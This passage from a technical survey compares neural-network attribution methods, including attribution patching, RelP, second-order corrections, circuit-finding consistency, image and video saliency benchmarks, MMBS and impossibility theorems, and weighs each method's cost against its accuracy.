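RelP is better than plain attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons and slightly worse in one, the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The largest improvement is on GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956, and most of the others are much smaller. Only two changes to the backward pass produced that improvement, which supports Nanda's suspicion that normalisation is a large part of the problem. On attention outputs, plain attribution patching was already close to activation patching in most models, which left little room for improvement.

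RelP's correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. A correlation doesn't show whether the scores are the right size, because doubling them all leaves it unchanged. A few components with very large effects can also dominate it.

A second experiment compared RelP with Integrated Gradients for finding circuits in Pythia-70M, using sentences in which the model must choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. The circuits consisted of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can interpret them more easily than neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found each circuit with 300 examples and tested it on 100 others. They measured its faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that remained when they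 set everything outside the circuit to its average activation.

Using one backward pass, RelP produced circuits about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with 10 steps, which takes ten passes. RelP's circuits were somewhat more faithful when they consisted of neurons. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison used a very small model and a simple task. Unlike Integrated Gradients, RelP requires someone to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

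### A second-order correction

Attribution patching assumes a constant slope, so its error comes from curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected effect = δ · ∂L/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives how fast each slope changes with each number in a. The table is far too large to compute for a big model, but the formula needs only its product with δ. One can get this product by computing the gradient, multiplying it by δ, and differentiating the result, which takes one more backward pass.

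Zhang and Wang find that most of the curvature comes from how later parts of the network respond to a patch. For single neurons, the total curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction that accounts only for the patched component therefore misses most of the error.

One correction is not always enough. In the saturated attention example, adding it raises the predicted fall from 0.0027 to 0.013, still far below 0.5, because the curvature at the starting point is almost zero too. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into K smaller changes and correct each one. The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column is Integrated Gradients with 10 steps for each head separately:

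| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five sub-steps | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

On GPT-2 and Llama, five sub-steps remove more than 80% of the error in the name task. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. The factual tasks improve little, and curvature may not be the main cause of the remaining errors. Integrated Gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35.

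The amount of extra computation depends on how one applies the correction. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one correction and ten for five sub-steps. With that many passes, the method makes little sense, because activation patching gives the exact answer for a head with one forward pass. They estimate that Integrated Gradients would take 25 days on a graphics processor for one task on Llama 3.1 8B, at 10,240 steps per prompt. Activation patching of the same 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes, about a twentieth of the computation.

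They also describe a version that corrects all the components at once, using two backward passes per prompt. Their timings for Pythia-410M, 0.8 seconds per prompt without the correction and 2.2 with it, are consistent with this version. But changing all the components at once brings in the interactions between them, as in EAP-IG. For L = a₁a₂, this version gives each activation a score of −½ instead of the correct −1.

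Zhang and Wang also compared the correction with AtP* on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, the error was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP* and 1.0% with the correction. For neurons, the errors were 35.2%, 33.8% and 11.7%. The comparison may be unfair to AtP*, because Zhang and Wang had to write their own version (no official code exists) and they list its cost as equal to that of plain attribution patching, although the original GradDrop repeats the backward pass for every layer.

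For neurons, a simpler remedy is to patch the value that comes out of the activation function. The 35.2% error is for patching the value that goes in. The true effect is the same for both, but the estimate for the outgoing value doesn't have to pass through the function, and its error on Pythia-410M was 4.3%. That is lower than the corrected error for the incoming value, and it requires no extra pass. Kramár and colleagues score neurons at this point for the same reason.

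Direct checks with activation patching can also replace the second-order correction for individual heads. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranks it 27th. The correction moves it up to 12th. Running activation patching on the top 30 heads would also have found this head and measured its effect exactly.

### Scoring without a second prompt

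All these methods need a second prompt that changes only one detail, which is easy to write for a sentence about John and Mary but hard for free-form text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second prompt. It starts from the direction in the model's last layer that raises the score of the chosen word, and carries this direction backward through the network. It scores each component by multiplying the component's activation by the direction that reaches it. This takes one forward and one backward pass.

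The method is close to AttnLRP and takes its softmax rule from it. Where the network multiplies two signals, Jantsch and colleagues let the user choose how to split the attribution between them. By default, half of the attribution at an attention head goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, the same split that AttnLRP's half-and-half rule produces.

To test the scores on Llama 3.1 8B, they restored the components in order of score and tracked the probability of the correct word as a percentage of its original value. On a set of factual sentences, the average was 123.5% for target propagation and 81.4% for attribution patching. The average can exceed 100% because components that favour the correct word are restored before those that oppose it. On the name task, the two methods were almost equal, at 86.9% and 84.4%. Ranking the attention heads by the size of their activations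 scored 93% on both tasks, better than attribution patching, and needed no backward pass. The test may not suit attribution patching, which predicts the effect of swapping in activations from another prompt, whereas here the components not yet restored were set to zero.

Jantsch and colleagues therefore compared their scores with activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads, using 200 prompts from the name task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Their rankings of all the heads agreed much less, at 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise.

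The method was also faster, especially on long texts. It took 5 seconds on the factual sentences, while activation patching took 15. On a reading test with long passages, it took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371. These times are presumably for scoring input words, because patching a thousand heads one by one would have taken far more than three times as long on the short sentences.

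Without a second prompt, the attribution scores reflect everything that raises the chosen word's score, including heads that raise the scores of names in general. Comparing two similar prompts would cancel out the effect of those heads. The attribution scores also miss components that help only by suppressing rival words, because the method traces only the chosen word's score.

### Do different methods find the same circuit?

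A circuit can be faithful to the model on one set of examples and still be a poor description of how the model does the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same components recur across examples, and whether they are specific to a task. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to five models, using 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They took the highest-scored 10% of components for each example, and defined a task's circuit as the components that made this cutoff in at least half of the task's examples.

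The results depended strongly on the size of the parts. Reuse is the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses, in percentage points, when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is:

| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
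| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent from example to example, but removing one damages other tasks almost as much as its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks, which probably do work that every task needs. Neuron circuits are more specific to their task, but they change from example to example. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

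EAP-IG and RelP also identified different parts as important. For the same task, their circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no shared parts. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, even though both methods are meant to approximate activation patching. Li and Subramani did not compare either method's scores with activation patching, so their results don't show which circuit is more accurate.

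## Tests that compare cost and accuracy on the same models

Two methods are hard to compare if one scores pixels and the other scores a late layer of the network. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) therefore tests each method at the same layers of the same classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Their main test is the grid test used for B-cos networks, with four photographs instead of nine. A map gets 1 if it puts all of a class's positive score on the photograph of that class, and 0.25 if it spreads the score evenly over all four.

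A low result doesn't prove that the map is wrong, because the classifier takes the whole grid as input. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the second dog affected the score for the first. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version, DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the network separately and has its own classification head. The other three photographs can't affect that head's output, so any attribution that falls on them is an error.

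At the input layer, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients did poorly on the ordinary grid, with positive scores almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did very badly at that layer. At the last layer before the classification head, where people normally apply Grad-CAM, the other two methods did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the last part of the network, which is an easier task.

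The ranking changes on DiFull. The gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero, so the gradient methods were nearly perfect at every layer. Grad-CAM did worse than it had on the ordinary grid because it averages the gradients over all positions before weighting the feature maps. When two photographs showed the same class, it highlighted both, although only one could affect the output.

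In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) repeated the tests on larger networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, and found the same trends. They also tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which could outperform every other method, but only with carefully chosen rules, and the best rules depended on the network.

### Blurring the map or filtering the gradient

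Rao and colleagues tried blurring a single finished map as a faster alternative to SmoothGrad. The blur takes no extra pass, and on images 448 pixels wide it had a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. They compared it with SmoothGrad, which used 15 noisy copies and the best noise level they found between 1% and 30%.

Blurring clearly improved localisation for Integrated Gradients on both networks and for Input×Gradient on VGG11, but it didn't help Input×Gradient on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which shifts values to centre them on zero. This makes the sign of a contribution nearly random and leaves much of the information in the biases, which Input×Gradient ignores. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring didn't help there either.

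A plausible reason for the gains is that blurring lets neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel. In a ReLU network, the Input×Gradient scores of a region add up to the region's contribution to the output, apart from the biases. Two neighbouring pixels with scores of 5 and −4 look like noise, but together they contribute 1. A blurred map shows roughly this local total.

The grid test favors blurring, however, because it only measures which quarter of the image contains the score. A map that places evidence 30 pixels from the right spot usually still gets full credit. Blurring also slightly lowered the DiFull results, because scores spread across the borders between photographs.

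*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) introduces FORGrad, a method that filters out the gradient's high spatial frequencies, which are the rapid changes from one pixel to the next. The paper traces much of this high-frequency noise to max pooling, which passes the signal back to only one position in each group. The gradient of a ResNet50 with average pooling instead had much less of this noise.

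The results below are for ResNet50. Faithfulness is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The correlation is between the explanation's scores and the measured drops in output, as in the NoiseGrad tests.

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Correlation (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
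| Plain gradient, filtered | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 46.6 |
| SmoothGrad, filtered | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 48.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 5.24 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 626 |

The filter improves faithfulness by 0.10, twice SmoothGrad's gain of 0.05, in about a fiftieth of the time. It achieves about a third of SmoothGrad's improvement in stability and none of its improvement in the correlation. Applying the filter to SmoothGrad raises SmoothGrad's faithfulness to 0.37, so the two methods remove partly different errors.

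The faithfulness column is biased towards the filter, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off frequency for each network and method to maximise faithfulness, though on other images. The correlation may be biased against the filter, because random maps of scattered pixels scored 0.31 and random smooth maps only 0.14, although neither contained any information about the network. Filtering helped less on a vision transformer, which has no max pooling.

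### Removing pixels and retraining (ROAR)

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to avoid testing a classifier on damaged images unlike its training data. A researcher removes the highest-scored pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new classifier on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A larger loss of accuracy means the removed pixels contained more of the useful information.

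The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and sometimes did worse. SmoothGrad uses many passes but did not improve on a single estimate. Two variants with the same number of passes did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies. If a pixel's gradient is 1 on half the copies and −1 on the other half, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while both variants give it 1. The extra passes seem to contain useful information that a plain average loses.

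Muzellec and colleagues found the same pattern without retraining. On ResNet50, the squared version of SmoothGrad had a faithfulness of 0.36, compared with 0.23 for SmoothGrad itself, and the two took about the same time.

One of the two main objections to ROAR is that it tests the data instead of the original model, which is why Gevaert and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. Suppose a dataset contains two identical features and the original classifier uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the first feature. But after someone removes that feature and retrains, the new classifier can use the second and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test.

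The other objection, raised in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), is that the retrained classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, for example, it leaves a bird-shaped hole. A random ranking leaves no such shape, which could help explain how it beat methods that do locate the object.

The 2018 results are therefore weak evidence that Integrated Gradients is no better than chance at explaining a given network. They are better evidence that extra passes don't guarantee a better ranking, because SmoothGrad and its squared version use the same gradients but got very different results.

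### Time and memory on video models (October 2026)

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, measured faithfulness, time and memory together on VideoMamba, a video classifier. VideoMamba is a state-space model. Instead of comparing all pairs of tokens, as attention does, it reads the tokens (here, patches of video frames) in order and updates a running state:

new state = a × old state + b × token

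The factors a and b depend on the video. With both held constant, the final state is a sum with one term per token. For example, suppose the first token adds 4 to the state, the second adds 3, and a is 0.5. The final state is then 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5, of which 2 comes from the first token and 3 from the second. READ uses this sum to score the tokens in one forward pass, with no backward pass. The split is exact inside each layer, but READ only approximates how later layers change it.

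The comparison also includes Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and MambaLRP, which adapts relevance propagation to these models and takes one forward and one backward pass. These results are for the middle-sized model. Faithfulness is again insertion minus deletion, measured over patches and frames together. A random map scored about −0.03.

| Method | Passes, forward + backward | Milliseconds | Peak memory (GB) | Faithfulness, Something-Something | Faithfulness, COIN |
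|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 1 + 0 | 21 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Layer-CAM | 1 + 1 | 125 | 3.06 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16 + 16 | 994 | 2.97 | 0.217 | 0.265 |
| MambaLRP, released code | 1 + 1 | 14,874 | 3.30 | same maps | same maps |
| MambaLRP, faster code | 1 + 1 | 97 | 3.73 | 0.474 | 0.610 |
| READ | 1 + 0 | 88 | 1.98 | 0.390 | 0.547 |
| READ, one layer at a time | 1 + 0 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.390 | 0.547 |

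Integrated Gradients took about ten times as long as the faster MambaLRP and was less than half as faithful on both datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Integrated Gradients ran with only 16 steps, far fewer than it usually needs. More steps might make it more faithful, but 50 would take about three seconds.

Run times can be misleading, as the two MambaLRP rows show. The released code takes 15 times as long as Integrated Gradients, even though MambaLRP needs a sixteenth of the passes, because the code processes tokens one at a time in a slow Python loop. Trędowicz and colleagues rewrote it with an optimised routine that produced practically the same maps about 150 times as fast.

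Integrated Gradients used no more memory than the one-pass methods, because it ran its steps one after another. READ uses much less because it has no backward pass. It can discard each layer's results as soon as it has scored them, so it needs only 0.05 GB more than classification alone.

The result for MambaLRP is more credible because READ's own developers ran the tests and READ was not the most faithful method overall. READ ranked whole frames better than MambaLRP on two of the three datasets, scoring 0.298 to MambaLRP's 0.253 on COIN. The other methods often gave the first frame the highest score, whatever it showed. VideoMamba reads that frame last, just before it classifies the video, so information from it has had the least time to fade from the model's state.

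### Thousands of gradients for one map (July 2026)

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, July 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of more computation. MMBS is a compromise between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. It puts the features in a random order, divides them into groups, and moves one group at a time from the baseline to the input, taking one gradient at a random point of each move. It then averages over many random orders. With a single group, this is Integrated Gradients with randomly placed steps. With one feature per group, it estimates the Shapley value.

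Schut and colleagues use 8 groups and 1,024 orders, which requires 8,192 gradients per image. By their timings, this takes nearly four minutes for ResNet50. Estimating the Shapley value directly took 696 seconds for one order, so 1,024 orders would take more than eight days.

They compared the methods with deletion scores on about 1,000 images per network. Lower is better, and the gradient counts follow from their settings:

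| Method | Gradients | Small network, clothing | ResNet50, photographs | Vision transformer, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.520 | 0.124 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 256 | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Guided IG | 256 | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| Integrated Gradients + SmoothGrad | 6,400 | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided IG + SmoothGrad | 6,400 | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
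| MMBS | 8,192 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| MMBS + SmoothGrad | 25,600 | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.028 |

More computation clearly helps here. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients takes 25 times as many gradients and lowers the deletion score by between a third and a little over half. MMBS needs only slightly more gradients than this combination and does much better, so how the gradients are combined also matters. But adding SmoothGrad to MMBS triples the number of gradients and makes all three scores worse.

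Grad-CAM is the only one-pass method in the study, and its blurry maps are at a disadvantage in deletion tests, which favour sharp ones. The study therefore doesn't show that a good map requires thousands of gradients. Schut and colleagues didn't test the plain gradient, relevance propagation or soft pullbacks, so it remains unknown how close those methods would come to MMBS.

### Why the rankings change

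The advantage of MMBS depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In the main comparison, MMBS used a baseline of zeros and the deletion test also replaced pixels with zeros. Schut and colleagues then varied the two separately on ResNet50, using five kinds of image for each. These are some of the deletion scores:

| Baseline of the method | Deleted pixels replaced with | Integrated Gradients | MMBS |
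|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Black | White | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| White | Black | 0.089 | 0.172 |
| Random noise | Black | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| Random noise | White | 0.028 | 0.020 |

MMBS beat Integrated Gradients whenever the baseline matched the values that the test used to replace removed pixels, but Integrated Gradients won 8 of the 20 combinations in which they differed. Part of the reason is that black pixels always get a score of zero with a black baseline, so the test does not remove them early. If the test paints removed pixels white, removing the black parts of a toucan might have the largest effect. With a baseline of random noise, MMBS beat Integrated Gradients on all five versions of the test, which is better evidence for MMBS than the main comparison.

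Two measures can rank the same maps in opposite orders. In the video study, MambaLRP's highest score fell inside a box around the hands or objects in 90% of frames, compared with 81% for READ. But READ placed 86% of its positive score inside the boxes, compared with 81% for MambaLRP. A fixed map centred on the middle of the frame, which uses neither the video nor the network, had its peak inside a box in 70% of frames, the same as Integrated Gradients.

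Which method does better also depends on the model. In the deletion results above, Guided IG did worse than Integrated Gradients on two networks and better on the transformer. READ ranked frames better than MambaLRP on COIN for the two larger video models but not for the smallest.

Networks with the same design can give different maps when they are trained from different random starting points. *Signal or noise?* tested this on networks that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks were all accurate, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52.

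Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this disagreement is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. If two features contain the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and another on the second, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. The proof, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean, shows that no ranking can be faithful and stable and also order every such pair. They propose averaging the scores over several trained models. This multiplies the computation again, and the averaged scores describe the group of models instead of the one in use.

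### A limit that more steps cannot remove

Even with exact Integrated Gradients scores, a user trying to infer a model's behaviour may do no better than random guessing. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. The result holds for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks.

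Three functions of one feature show why, all with baseline 0 and input 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Complete score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness forces the score to be 1 in all three cases, but raising x slightly above 2 leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third. Nobody can tell from the score which will happen. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because such a model can be a sum of functions like these, one for each feature.

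This matters when people use attributions to decide what to change. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. A large positive score for income means only that the applicant's current income raised the output compared with the baseline. A further increase might not raise it again.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. With one backward pass, it gives the correct slopes of 0, ½ and −1, so it can predict the effect of a tiny change but not a large one. Restricting the models also makes it possible to get the slope from a feature's score. In a linear model, the slope is the score divided by the feature's distance from the baseline. The same is true of the networks without bias terms described earlier, where Integrated Gradients equals Input×Gradient, as long as the feature isn't zero.

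A user who knows which change matters can also make that change and run the model again. Testing one change takes a single forward pass, which is less computation than any gradient method needs. Bilodeau and colleagues find that repeated queries of this kind can work better than complicated attribution methods when the question is precise.

The theorem shows what can go wrong but not how often trained networks behave like the third function. It also doesn't cover every use of the scores. Schut and colleagues point out that MMBS is complete and linear in expectation and still gets very low deletion scores. Deletion moves features back towards a baseline, which is close to the comparison that complete scores describe.

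*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a related problem that extra passes can't fix either. Suppose x₁ is a useful signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise alone, and a model subtracts x₂ from x₁ to recover the signal. The gradient, relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients all give x₂ a non-zero score, even though x₂ by itself is unrelated to the answer. Because the model is linear, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores with one step as with a thousand. The scores are faithful, because the model does use x₂, but if the model were diagnosing a disease, a doctor who took x₂ for a symptom would be wrong.
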